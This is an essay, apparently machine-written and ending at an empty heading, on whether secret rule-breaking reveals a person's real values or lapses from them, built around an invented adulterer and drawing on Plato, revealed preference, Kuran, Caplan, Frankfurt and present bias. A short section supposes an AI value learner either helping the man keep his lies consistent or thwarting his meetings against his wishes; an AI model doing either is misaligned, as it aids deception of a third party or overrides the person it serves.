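# Does Secret Rule-Breaking Show What People Value, or Where They Fall Short?

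## What secret rule-breaking is and why its meaning is disputed

Secret rule-breaking means breaking a moral, social or legal rule while taking steps to avoid discovery. Examples include cheating on exams, not declaring income and having marital affairs. Many people who do these things also defend the rule in public, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret. The hidden act might show what the person wants, with the public defence serving to conceal it. Or the person might sincerely believe in the rule but fail to follow it. Philosophers have argued about such cases since antiquity, and psychologists and economists have more recently studied them using experiments and records of behaviour.

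Martin, an invented example, is married and helps run a marriage-preparation course at his church, where he tells couples that fidelity is the foundation of everything else. He once said the same in a letter to the local paper, and he thinks badly of a friend who left his wife for another woman. For the past eight months, Martin has been sleeping with a colleague without his wife's knowledge, and he keeps a second phone for the affair.

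On one reading, the affair reflects Martin's true preference. He could have stayed faithful, he knew what he risked either way, and he kept choosing the affair. Economists use the term revealed preference for a ranking inferred from what someone chooses when alternatives are available. On this reading, Martin's speeches are what a man in his position has to say. They are an example of what the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure.

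The other reading is that the affair is a lapse. Martin believes what he tells the couples and accepts it as a standard for himself, but desire or habit overcomes him, as when a man who has sworn off cigarettes smokes one. If so, the affair shows how strong the temptation was, but it is poor evidence of how he wants to live.

Some writers reject the choice between these two. Martin may want both things, or want different things in different company, and there may be no further fact about which want is really his.

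Part of the dispute is over the word "really". People often say that a man's failures show what he really wants, and Turner, in *Moral Weakness, Self-Deception and Self-Knowledge*, points out that this is ambiguous. In one sense, a person's most real wants are those that cause his actions, and by that test Martin really wants the affair. In another sense, they are the wants he is committed to, the ones he would rather have acted on. A man can disown the desire he gave in to while admitting that it was his and that he acted on it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Martin's conduct so far and still disagree about what he really wants. Their disagreement would not be only verbal, because the two readings lead to different expectations about Martin, such as what he would do if his church dropped its objection to affairs, or whether he would welcome the colleague's transfer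 to another city.

### Avowed and endorsed values

An avowed value is one that a person professes, sincerely or not. An endorsed value is one that a person accepts on reflection as a standard for their own conduct, whether or not they live up to it. Martin plainly avows fidelity, and the dispute is about whether he also endorses it.

The values a person professes can differ completely from the values the person has. Uriah Heep, the clerk in Dickens's *David Copperfield*, professes humility and loyalty to an employer whom he is working to ruin. The philosophical paper *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* uses him to illustrate this distinction, and it divides the values a person has into commitments and cares. In its terms, a commitment combines a judgement that something is good or required with at least some motivation to act accordingly. A care is a disposition to respond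 emotionally to how something fares, and it needs no such judgement. A vengeful person, for example, may think the hatred that moves him is unjustified. An endorsed value is close to a commitment. Martin's attachment to his colleague could be a care that he condemns, in which case the affair would express something real about him but not a standard he accepts.

Martin himself may not know whether his avowal is sincere. Statman (1997), in *Hypocrisy and self-deception*, argues that consciously and consistently deceiving everyone around you tends to be self-defeating, and that hypocrites do better by coming to believe their own story. If that is right, few people's avowals are clearly sincere or clearly insincere.

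Turner goes further and argues that a person's own awareness at the time can never establish that he was weak. Martin can be certain that he thought he was doing wrong and still be mistaken in thinking that he held the belief he was acting against, because introspection cannot distinguish a genuine conviction from one he deceives himself into claiming. Confessing to weakness can even be part of the self-deception, since a man who says "I was weak" can go on thinking that he holds the belief. Turner's example is a father who has a plausible excuse each time he smacks his son too hard, forgets the boy's birthday, or buys him toys that only frustrate him. His hostility to the child becomes apparent only when someone considers the incidents together. Turner therefore wants evidence from long stretches of a person's life, but concedes that judgements based on it remain uncertain.

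### Hypocrisy, weakness of will and change of mind

A gap between word and deed has more than one possible explanation. In *Hypocrisy, Change of Mind, and Weakness of Will*, Szabados and Soifer (1999) observe that all three typically involve such a gap. They treat the three as different concepts that have fuzzy boundaries between them and do not seem morally equivalent.

Weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement about what is best, or giving up a resolution too easily. In *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, Isserow and Klein (2017) describe a dieter who praises the Atkins diet for weeks and then eats chocolate mud cake. When someone has changed their mind, their action fits what they now think but not what they said before. For example, a woman promises her family that she will stay a virgin until marriage, later decides there is nothing wrong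 with premarital sex, and sleeps with her boyfriend. Isserow and Klein's example of hypocrisy is a friend who rebukes you for going to the butcher but secretly eats bacon.

Martin's conduct could fit any of these descriptions, though it is easy to overlook the possibility that he changed his mind. He may have believed in fidelity when he joined the course, stopped believing in it two years ago, and kept quiet because he had too much to lose by saying so. His avowal would then reflect a belief he no longer held, but outwardly he would look just like a man who still believes in fidelity and keeps failing at it.

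Some philosophers deny that weakness of will exists in the strict sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, R. M. Hare agreed with Socrates that nobody who genuinely and fully holds that he ought to do one thing can do another instead. If they are right, Martin does not fully hold that he ought to be faithful, and the lapse reading fails. But Hare's conclusion follows from his general theory of value judgements, so it is not evidence about Martin in particular and will not persuade anyone who rejects the theory.

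Calling someone a hypocrite does not settle whether he held the value he broke. People often use the word to mean that he never held it, which would make hypocrisy a rival explanation to weakness of will. Isserow and Klein instead define hypocrites as people who have undermined their claim to moral authority, meaning their standing to guide and condemn others, by a mismatch between their judgements and their actions. They compare moralising to a "buy now, pay later" scheme, in which a person gets esteem for his words and is then expected to live up to them. Their definition deliberately leaves open what causes the mismatch. Under it, Martin has lost his standing to lecture couples whether he never believed what he tells them or believes it and cannot keep to it.

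*Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* illustrates this with two invented versions of Ted Haggard, a real preacher who condemned homosexuality and had secret sexual encounters with a man. In the first, Haggard sincerely condemns homosexual acts, gives in once, is horrified at himself, tells his congregation, resigns and stops preaching on the subject. He is weak-willed but not a hypocrite. In the second, he has lost his post but cannot stop having the encounters. He reproaches himself every time, but quickly puts it out of his mind because dwelling on it would damage his idea of himself as a pious man, and he still silently blames others for the same thing. The paper counts this second Haggard as a hypocrite, even though his self-blame is genuine, because he demands that others take responsibility and does not do so himself. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller had argued that what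 distinguishes hypocrites is an unfair readiness to blame others but not themselves. The second Haggard is a counterexample if his self-blame is real. That seems possible, since Martin too might be sincerely miserable as he drives home from his colleague's flat and still teach the class on Thursday.

Ordinary use of the word is looser still. Alicke, Gordon and Rose, in *Hypocrisy*, gave short stories to 959 psychology students at a large university in the American Midwest and asked whether the person in each was hypocritical. Each version of a story went to a different group of about 107 students. In one version of one story, a woman who has campaigned against drugs refuses painkillers after a serious back injury, gives in one day, and never takes them again. Only 11.9% called her a hypocrite. The figure was 45.5% when she became addicted after giving in, 64.4% when she took pills once at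 a party under pressure from friends, and 91.8% when she had no injury and took them often because she liked the feeling.

Although the results so far suggest that people excuse a single failure of will, most did not excuse a priest who preached against adultery. When he resisted a married parishioner for months and then slept with her once, 83.2% called him a hypocrite. When he went on to have a long affair, 91.8% did, but the difference could be due to chance. Of those who read that the woman had changed her mind about celibacy, 37.6% called her a hypocrite, compared with 48.2% of those who read that she still stood by her promise but gave in to desire. That difference could also be due to chance. When a student cheated in exams while privately believing that cheating was wrong, 48.1% called him a hypocrite, but 91.2% did if he also secretly despised other cheats.

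Most of these students would probably have condemned Martin, who holds a position of trust, despises his friend and is eight months into his rule-breaking. Their condemnation would tell us little about his values. The priest who held out for months is at least as plausible a case of weakness of will as the woman with the bad back, but the students seem to have held his office against him. The results also come from one fairly uniform group of students, and Alicke and colleagues, who regarded the work as exploratory, did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

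In psychology, *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* makes a similar distinction between motives. In "moral hypocrisy", people aim to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. In "overpowered integrity", people mean to be moral but give up that aim once they see what it will require of them. The paper reports evidence of both. If that evidence holds up, neither reading is true of everyone, and we can't tell from a general theory of human nature which kind of man Martin is.

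### What people hide from

The fact that a man hides an affair may reveal something about him. One might think he must be ashamed of it, or just as easily that he must be a schemer.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Costs of the Secrets We Keep* reports that the psychologist Michael Slepian and his colleagues define secrecy as an intention rather than an action. A person has a secret from the moment he means to hold the information back, which can be months or years after the deed. He can still have a secret if someone else knows it. Salerno and Slepian (2022) cite earlier work in which about 60% of the secrets people keep were known to at least one other person. Martin's colleague knows Martin's secret, so it is more useful to ask whom or what Martin is hiding from.

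Salerno and Slepian give the plainest reason for secrecy, which is that people hide their own misdeeds to avoid punishment and damage to their reputation. Martin stands to lose his marriage and his place on the course whether he regards the affair as the best part of his life or as a disgrace.

Fear of disapproval can also explain secrecy on either reading. Slepian told the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that people keep secrets largely for protection, including of their reputation. A man who prefers the affair still wants to keep his good name, while one who is failing to be faithful fears that his friends will judge him by that failure alone.

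Martin's secrecy may also concern the wife he has wronged. The secrecy expert in Salon's *We all keep the same kinds of secrets* (2022) mentions secrets that people keep to protect others or avoid burdening them. Martin may want to spare his wife pain over something he intends to end. He may equally be fond of her but intend to continue, and see that the arrangement will last only as long as she doesn't know about it.

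Last, people hide their rule-breaking because they share the standard by which others would judge them. The same expert mentions secrets that people keep out of their own shame. This reason comes closest to supporting the lapse reading, since someone who is ashamed of breaking a rule seems to accept it. But people can also be ashamed of breaking rules they no longer believe in. Someone who gave up his parents' religion decades ago may still flush when he breaks one of its rules, which in the terms used above is a care without a commitment. A man may also want everyone else, including his wife, to follow a rule, and yet dread being judged by it himself. Genuine shame would be some evidence of a lapse if observers could distinguish it from the fear of being caught, but this is hard to do from outside.

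An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if one makes it more likely than the other does. Both explanations make it likely that Martin would hide the affair. His secrecy does rule out the possibility that he has rejected the rule and does not care who finds out, and it shows that he knows the rule and expects others to enforce it. The details may be more useful than the secrecy alone. Buying a second phone before the first evening together suggests planning, which makes it less likely that he was overcome in the moment, while deleting messages the morning after is consistent with either explanation.

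### Why a value learner needs an answer

A value learner is a system, usually an AI, that infers what people value from evidence such as their behaviour and statements, so that it can act on those values. One technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

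That search requires an assumption about how the person turns goals into actions. Researchers call this assumed procedure the planner. Suppose a woman drives to work every day by the longer of two roads. If we assume she is rational and well informed, she must like something about the long road. If we assume she is bad with maps, she may simply want to get to work and be going the wrong way. In Martin's case, assuming a rational planner suggests that he ranks the affair above fidelity, while assuming a planner that gives way to whatever is close at hand leaves open that he ranks fidelity first. Someone still has to choose between the two readings, but now does so by choosing which planner to assume.

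The evidence is also lopsided, because public records hold mostly the conduct that people are willing to show. Martin's letter is in the newspaper's archive, but his second phone is in a drawer, so a system that learned only from public records would infer that he is as devoted to fidelity as a faithful husband. Correcting for unseen conduct is a separate statistical problem. Even a system with every message from the second phone would still have to decide whether the affair reflects his preference or a lapse. If it took the affair as his preference, it might help him book the hotel and keep his lies consistent, and so help him wreck what he cares about most. If it took the affair as a lapse, it might make it harder for him to see his colleague, and it could be overriding what he wants for the sake of a value he has only professed.

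## The case that hidden conduct shows what a person values

One argument is that Martin's affair shows his true preference. Other people reward those who keep the rules and punish those who break them, so a man's public conduct reflects both what he wants and what he can get away with. If he is sure that nobody will find out, rewards and punishments no longer affect his choice, so on this argument he does whatever he ranks above the alternatives.

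Martin's speeches earn him approval at church whether or not he means them. He gets no approval for the affair, and it could end his marriage, so it is hard to explain unless he wants it.

### The ring of Gyges

The best-known version of the argument is in Book II of Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd in Lydia who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He claims that both men would steal, kill and sleep with whomever they liked, and he takes this as a sign that people act justly only because others force them to.

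Glaucon can also explain why such people would defend justice in public. If they met someone who owned the ring and refused to use it, they would privately think him a fool but praise him to one another, because each is afraid of being wronged.

Glaucon does not believe the argument but puts it as strongly as he can so that Socrates will answer it. His claim that the two men would behave alike is a prediction, and experimenters have since tested weaker versions of it by giving people chances to cheat that nobody could trace. But even if the prediction is right, the just man may still have valued justice. The ring removes the punishment for stealing, but it also lets him walk into any house at any hour, so he faces temptations that other people never meet. If he holds out for a month and then steals, he may have wanted to steal all along, or the month of temptation may have worn him down.

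### Revealed preference and the price of an offence

Economists have a more exact form of this inference, called revealed preference. In *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, Ostapiuk (2022) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to base the theory of consumer choice on what economists can observe. A shopper who takes x when she could have had y reveals a preference for x over y. Her choices are consistent if she does not also reveal a preference for y over x, a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference.

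According to Ostapiuk, Samuelson wanted a theory of choice in which preference and utility did not matter at all. He did not mean to uncover what was in the shopper's mind, so anyone who uses revealed preference to find out what Martin really values expects more from the theory than Samuelson did.

Martin also looks inconsistent at first. He turns down dinner with his colleague when his wife is in town and accepts when she is away. If both are choices between the affair and fidelity, he has broken the weak axiom. We can remove the inconsistency by describing his options more fully. He prefers an affair his wife doesn't discover to fidelity, and fidelity to an affair she does discover. But then we can infer from his hidden choice only how he ranks a secret affair against fidelity, not what he thinks of affairs in general.

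Revealed preference cannot show that Martin wasn't weak, either. Ostapiuk points out that economists who rely on the theory assume from the start that people do what is best for them, which leaves no room for weakness of will. Whatever Martin had done, someone who assumes this would have concluded that he did what he most wanted, so the affair is no evidence for the assumption.

Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* extended the economics of choice to law-breaking by treating an offence as a gamble. Let Y be what the offender gains, including psychological as well as financial gains, p the probability of conviction, and f the punishment expressed in money. The offender's expected utility is then

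EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the utility he gets from a given sum. He commits the offence if this is more than he could expect from using his time and resources in some other way.

Suppose a plumber can save £3,000 by leaving cash jobs off his tax return, a conviction would cost him £10,000, and he cares only about how much money he ends up with on average. If the chance of conviction is 40%, the average penalty is £4,000, which is more than he would save, so he declares the income. If the chance is 10%, the average penalty is only £1,000, so he evades. His desires are the same in both cases, and only the risk has changed. On this reasoning, Becker held that some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does.

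This is close to Glaucon's claim about the two rings, but Becker's formula can also describe a plumber with scruples. Suppose he would give up £2,500 to avoid feeling like a cheat. Evasion is then worth only £500 to him, so he evades only if the chance of conviction is below 5%. If the tax office stops checking cash jobs, he will evade just as a man without scruples would. An observer could infer from this that the plumber's honesty was worth less than £3,000 to him, but not whether it was worth £2,500 or nothing. In the same way, Martin's affair shows that fidelity did not outweigh what the affair offered him, though he may still have valued it.

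### Backing a norm that one rejects

Becker's model explains why someone might break a rule in secret, but not why he would also publicly defend the rule. Kuran's theory of preference falsification addresses this. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which the person would express if nobody could reward or punish him for it, from the public preference he conveys to others.

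In Kuran's account, someone deciding what to say in public weighs three kinds of benefit. Intrinsic utility comes from what the group decides, reputational utility from how others treat him because of what he said, and expressive utility from speaking his mind. In a large group, one voice makes almost no difference to the decision, so the speaker mostly chooses between his reputation and the satisfaction of being truthful.

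Suppose Martin no longer believes that adultery is wrong. His church is discussing whether to keep a rule that bars adulterers from teaching. He would gain 40 units of utility if the church dropped the rule, but speaking against it would raise the chance of that by only one percentage point, an expected gain of 0.4 units. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

| What Martin does | Intrinsic | Reputational | Expressive | Total |
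|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs the rule | 0 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Opposes the rule | 0.4 | −10 | 6 | −3.6 |

Martin backs the rule, although he would be glad to see it go. If opinion in the church softened, so that he would lose only 2 units of reputation by opposing the rule, opposing it would be worth 4.4 and he would speak out, even though his private preference hadn't changed. Other members may be making the same calculation, in which case each could mistake the others' support for conviction.

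The affair is a better guide to this Martin's beliefs than his speeches are. However, a Martin who sincerely believed in the rule would also defend it, since he would gain the same reputation while speaking his mind. Kuran's theory shows how a man could come to defend a rule he rejects, but we would need other evidence to conclude that Martin rejects it. That evidence might come from what people say and do after the pressure on them has lifted.

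### Regret and excuses

So far the hidden-preference reading has covered a man who knows he is pretending, but it also has to explain the Martin who drives home miserable and tells himself he was weak. Bryan Caplan (2007), an economist at George Mason University, claims that much, and perhaps most, of what people say about their "self-control" problems reflects social desirability bias and not real inner conflict. A post on the economics website Econlib (2014) defines this bias as the tendency to answer questions in ways that others will view favourably.

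Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, gives the example of a drunkard who has lost his wife and children. Suppose he really does prefer alcohol to his family. He probably won't admit it, because people judge unrepentant sinners more harshly. He gets some pity if he says he was a fool, and horrified looks if he says he likes whiskey better than his wife and children. Either way, he can go on drinking. Caplan adds that expressing regret is a good way to deflect legal sanctions as well as social ones.

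Martin would have the same incentive if his wife found the second phone. "I was weak" would serve him better than "I would do it again", whichever was true. But that incentive doesn't explain what he thinks on the drive home, when he has no audience. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raises this difficulty by mentioning that he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone.

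Defenders of the reading can answer that a man may put on a show without knowing it. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson extend Statman's argument about hypocrites to people in general, and claim that we often hide our selfish motives even from ourselves. Most of their examples are respectable activities, such as giving to charity. People say they give to help, but they give more when others are watching and seldom check how much good a charity does. Simler and Hanson conclude that donors also want to look generous. Similarly, Caplan suggests in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers do not experience it as deception.

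If they are right, Martin's private misery no longer counts as evidence for or against the hidden-preference reading. Turner's doubts about introspection would also suggest this.

Simler and Hanson's account also raises a problem for the argument from secrecy. They treat the desire for a good reputation as one of a person's own motives, and often a strong one. That desire has little effect on what people do when nobody is watching, so secret conduct doesn't reflect everything a person wants. We therefore cannot simply treat it as the person's own ranking of what matters, with outside influences removed.

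Caplan would rather look at what people do to change, such as whether they use commitment devices. These are steps people take in advance to make a later choice impossible or more expensive. In 2007, academics at Yale were about to launch stickK, a website where people sign contracts to forfeit money if they miss a goal such as losing weight. Caplan predicted that it would remain a niche service, because he thought most alcoholics and obese people don't want to change if that means being unpleasantly sober or hungry. Writing for Econlib (2014), he reported that stickK had about $17 million at stake and claimed credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. He considered this impressive for a start-up but an "abject failure" by national standards, and concluded that there was little demand for self-control.

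This is weak evidence about people in general and weaker still about Martin. One reader of the Econlib post pointed to Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members weigh themselves in front of one another. A reader of the 2007 post observed that a contract only adds to an incentive that has already failed, so someone who wants to change but doubts that he can may reasonably refuse to bet on himself. Secret rule-breakers also have a reason to avoid contracts that involve being checked on, because signing one could expose them. Martin could hardly sign a contract to end his affair without revealing it to the person checking on him.

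### Caplan's test and the objection from compulsion

In a 2018 post for Econlib, Caplan also compares "I can't stop drinking" with "I can't come to your party", which usually means that the speaker would rather do something else. He bases the comparison on a distinction in consumer theory between constraints, which limit what a person can do, and preferences, which are what the person wants to do. He follows the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz in arguing that most mental illnesses are unusual preferences.

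To decide unclear cases, Caplan asks whether changing the incentives alone could change someone's behaviour. He calls this the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". A paralysed man will not walk at gunpoint, so his paralysis is a constraint. An alcoholic who stops drinking at gunpoint was able to be sober all along and preferred not to be. Few people are ever threatened this way, but Caplan cites research showing that users buy less of a hard drug when its price rises, and that a high percentage of heavy users of alcohol and drugs will stop for a moderate payment. By this test, Martin's affair is clearly a preference, since he would cancel the hotel if he saw his wife's car outside it.

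The test gives odd results for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people feel driven to repeat acts such as washing their hands. Most could stop for a while at gunpoint, so by Caplan's reasoning they must prefer to wash. A reader commenting on Alexander's post objected that this is like saying a man with a broken foot isn't injured because he would climb the stairs at gunpoint. Another reader defended Caplan by suggesting that people with OCD have an unusually strong preference for certainty, such as certainty that their hands are clean. Someone with the disorder replied that the rituals can have nothing to do with certainty. People may touch a red dish whenever they go out the back door, for fear that their mother will die if they don't, even though they know the dish makes no difference.

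Alexander described an executive whose flu keeps him in bed and unable to concentrate, and asked why Caplan calls this a constraint but calls the same behaviour in a depressed woman a preference. Caplan replied that physical illness usually reduces both ability and desire. When he is ill, he doesn't feel like lifting weights, but he also can't lift as much, whereas someone who is "sick of" his job has lost only the desire to do it. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replied that nobody with flu is worried about how much they can lift.

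Caplan's reply would work better for the broken foot, which limits how fast a person can climb even at gunpoint. It works less well for the person who washes her hands fifty times a day, since her hands and legs work normally. Caplan would have to say that her washing is a preference, and some of his evidence suggests that it is. He cites programmes in which psychiatric patients earned tokens for good behaviour and exchanged them for snacks, magazines and other benefits. The tokens reduced ritualistic behaviour, among other symptoms. He could add, as he does about drinkers, that people often wish they had different preferences, and that this does not turn a preference into a disease.

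That last reply may be enough for an argument about what counts as an illness, but it doesn't settle the question about values. If a woman prefers to wash but wishes she didn't, the gun test shows only that she could stop. It doesn't show whether the preference or the wish reflects what she values. Those who think Martin was weak already agree that he could have stayed faithful, so they can accept Caplan's result and still deny that the affair shows how he wants to live.

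### Wanting the rule and breaking it

Even if Martin does prefer the affair, with no weakness or compulsion involved, he could still be sincere when he defends fidelity, because a person can want a rule to exist and also want to be an exception to it.

Suppose a tax evader gets 12 units of utility if he evades and everyone else pays, because he keeps his money and still has roads and hospitals. He gets 10 if everyone pays, including him, and 2 if nobody pays. Economists call him a free rider, someone who enjoys what others pay for without contributing. He evades when he can do so unseen, because 12 is more than 10. He also supports tax enforcement, because he would be much worse off if nobody paid than if everybody did. His evasion and his support for enforcement are both sincere, and both follow from the same ranking of outcomes.

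He might even support enforcement that would end his own evasion. Suppose the government proposes audits that would make everyone pay, which would give him 10. Without them, he will keep getting 12 unless evasion spreads until nobody pays, in which case he will get 2. If he gives this collapse a probability of q, his expected payoff without audits is 12(1 − q) + 2q, or 12 − 10q, which is less than 10 when q is above 0.2. So if he thinks a collapse is more than 20% likely, he will vote for the audits, even in a secret ballot. If he thinks it less likely, he will oppose them, though he would still be happy for the tax office to audit everyone else.

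Glaucon describes much the same ranking before he tells the story of the ring. He says that people think it best to do wrong without being punished and worst to suffer wrong without being able to take revenge, and that they agree to laws as a compromise between the two. The shepherd who steals while invisible therefore has no reason to want theft made legal, and once he is king, he will want his subjects to obey the law more than ever.

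Martin would keep a second phone and teach the class on Thursdays whether he had stopped believing in fidelity, as in the example of Kuran's theory, or was a free rider. In the first case, he would vote in a secret ballot to drop his church's rule against adultery. As a free rider, he would vote to keep it, because he wants his wife to be faithful and would like other people's marriages to last. The affair is equally good evidence for both explanations, because it shows that he prefers to have the affair in secret but not that he wants the rule abolished.

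The free-riding Martin means what he tells the couples, at least as a wish about how they should live. But he doesn't fully endorse fidelity, because he doesn't accept it as a standard for himself. This separates him from a man who believes in fidelity and keeps failing at it. Both would vote to keep the rule, but if the colleague took a job in another city, the man who was failing might feel some relief, while the free rider would only be sorry to lose her.

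## The case that hidden conduct is a lapse from values the person holds

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts two people who pursue the same excessive pleasures. The self-indulgent person has decided to pursue them and thinks he is right to, so he is unlikely to regret it. The weak-willed person pursues them against his own decision and is likely to regret it. Aristotle admits that their actions look alike. He repeats an old joke that the people of Miletus are not stupid but do what stupid people do, and says that weak-willed people likewise do unjust things without being unjust.

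On this view, a weak-willed person keeps his conviction about how to live even when he fails to act on it. Aristotle therefore thinks that he can be cured and that the self-indulgent person cannot. He compares weakness to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and vice to dropsy, which is continuous. If Martin is weak-willed, a friend who wants to help him does not have to convince him that fidelity matters. If he is self-indulgent, the friend would have to change Martin's basic view of how to live, and Aristotle doubts that argument can do that.

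People can act from weakness even after deliberating. Aristotle observes that some people deliberate and then fail to stick to what they decided, while others act before they have thought. He judges the first group more harshly because they gave in to a weaker passion.

Regret is an uncertain sign, since Caplan's drunkard could fake it. Aristotle's contrast depends on whether the person is acting against a conviction he holds, and more recent philosophers have tried to explain what holding a conviction involves.

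### Desires, values and resolutions

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt explains lapses from a person's own values through desires about desires. A person may have conflicting first-order desires, such as wanting to take a drug and wanting not to. If he also wants one of these desires to move him to act, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

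Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan cleverly to get the drug but does not care which of his desires wins. The unwilling addict's craving is literally his own desire, but he has sided with his wish to abstain, so it makes sense for him to say that the craving moves him against his will.

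Martin wants to see his colleague and also wants to be faithful. If he wants to act on his desire to be faithful, he resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, although he is presumably less helpless, and the affair is a lapse. If he doesn't care which desire he acts on, he is a wanton about fidelity and the affair is not a lapse. He might even want his scruples to stop interfering with the affair, since Frankfurt says that second-order volitions can be capricious and need not have a moral basis. In that case, going home early out of guilt would be the lapse. So we cannot tell whether the affair is a lapse until we know which desire, if either, Martin wants to act on.

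*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) distinguishes valuing from desiring. To value something is to think it good, but a person can desire something without thinking it good at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends he would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

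People can also be estranged from a desire that lasts for years. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and give him no reason to act. He contrasts this man with a celibate who values sex but values celibacy more. Martin could be like either of them. He may see nothing good in the affair, or he may value his colleague's company but value his marriage more. In the second case, the affair would show something he values and would still be a lapse.

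On Watson's account, an aversion that comes only from someone's upbringing is not one of his values, even if he feels guilty when he acts against it. Martin's guilt could come from his upbringing alone, like the shame of the man who gave up his parents' religion. The fervour of Martin's Thursday classes could have the same source.

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat, and he thinks philosophers have been wrong to equate it with acting against one's judgement. Resolutions are intentions that people form partly to defeat the contrary desires they expect to have. Giving one up is sometimes reasonable. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it is like, would be stubborn to persist once he was desperately thirsty.

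Holton's example is a man convinced he should give up meat who still eats it. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop, Holton thinks his behaviour is odd and blameworthy but not weak. By the same reasoning, Martin is weak-willed if he ends the affair every Sunday and phones his colleague every Tuesday. If he thinks the affair is wrong but has never tried to end it, he is acting against his judgement without being weak-willed in Holton's sense.

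Holton later became less sure that his definition matched ordinary usage. He and Josh May ran experiments on how people use the term "weakness of will", and in *What in the world is weakness of will?* they tentatively conclude that several factors affect whether people apply it, including whether someone broke a resolution and whether they acted against their own judgement. We therefore don't need to choose between the definitions here, but evidence of a broken resolution may be easier to find. If Martin resolved to stop, he may have told his colleague that it was over or deleted her number.

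Temptation can also change what a person thinks is best. Holton argues that it typically does, and Watson too says that a desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts. At nine in the evening, Martin may sincerely think that he deserves some happiness and that the affair does no harm. By midnight he may just as sincerely think the opposite, so his answer would depend on when we asked him.

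Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, discusses the related case of people who say they want to be more rational but do not behave that way in his 2007 post *Self-deception: Hypocrisy or Akrasia?* He argues that we need not assume they are hypocrites. The part of a person that speaks may mean what it says, and we can ally ourselves with that part even if akrasia, or weakness of will, keeps defeating it. He calls it controversial to treat people's impulses and subconscious pressures as their "real selves" rather than the moral reasoning they put into words, and says that if we did, we should call akrasia strength of will.

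Applied to Martin, this would mean he fails whenever he stays home with his wife. That sounds absurd if he believes in fidelity. But if he stopped believing in it two years ago and stays home only because he is afraid of his church, it is a fair description. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to assume that the affair shows who Martin really is, but no reason to think Martin is sincere.

### Present bias

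Economists use present bias to explain how someone can plan to do one thing and then do another without any outside pressure. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that people reverse an earlier plan when the moment comes. Ostapiuk gives the example of choosing between $100 in 30 days and $105 in 31 days. Most people choose to wait the extra day for the larger sum. When the choice is between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, almost everyone takes the $100.

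A simple model of this multiplies the value of anything that comes later than today by a fixed factor, here 0.5. Today, $100 in 30 days is worth $50 and $105 in 31 days is worth $52.50, so waiting for the $105 is better. After 30 days, the $100 is worth $100 and the $105 is still worth only $52.50, so taking the $100 is better.

Now suppose that an evening with his colleague is worth 10 to Martin at the time and costs him 15 the next day, in guilt, lies and worry. The factor is again 0.5, with no other discounting. The day before, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so the evening is worth

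0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5,

and he plans to stay at home. When the evening arrives, the pleasure is immediate and he halves only the cost:

10 − 0.5 × 15 = +2.5.

So he goes, although nothing about the evening has changed except how close it is.

Owen is also married and is just like Martin, except that an evening with a colleague brings him a loss of only 6 the next day. The day before, the evening is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +2 to him, and at the time it is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = +7, so he plans it and then has it. If we saw only the two men arriving at their hotels, we could not tell them apart.

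With a pleasure of 10 and a factor of 0.5, a man plans to stay home but goes when the moment comes if the later cost is between 10 and 20. Below 10 he plans to go and does, and above 20 he stays home even when the moment comes. In Caplan's test, seeing his wife's car would raise the likely cost far above 20, so even a weak-willed Martin would cancel.

Martin and Owen differ in what they would do the day before. If Martin knew that he was going to give in, he would pay up to 2.5 to make the evening impossible, for example by agreeing to work a late shift. Owen would pay nothing to prevent his evening, and up to 2 to stop someone else from cancelling it. A person's willingness to use a commitment device can therefore reveal a conflict that isn't visible in the act itself.

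However, Martin will pay for prevention only if he expects to fail, so a refusal to pay does not prove that he prefers the affair. He might be sure every Monday that he will stay at home on Tuesday. A willingness to pay does not prove that he values fidelity either, because the cost of 15 might consist entirely of fear that his wife will find out. To learn whether he cares about fidelity itself, we would need to know whether he would still pay if she could never find out.

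### Choosing what to choose from

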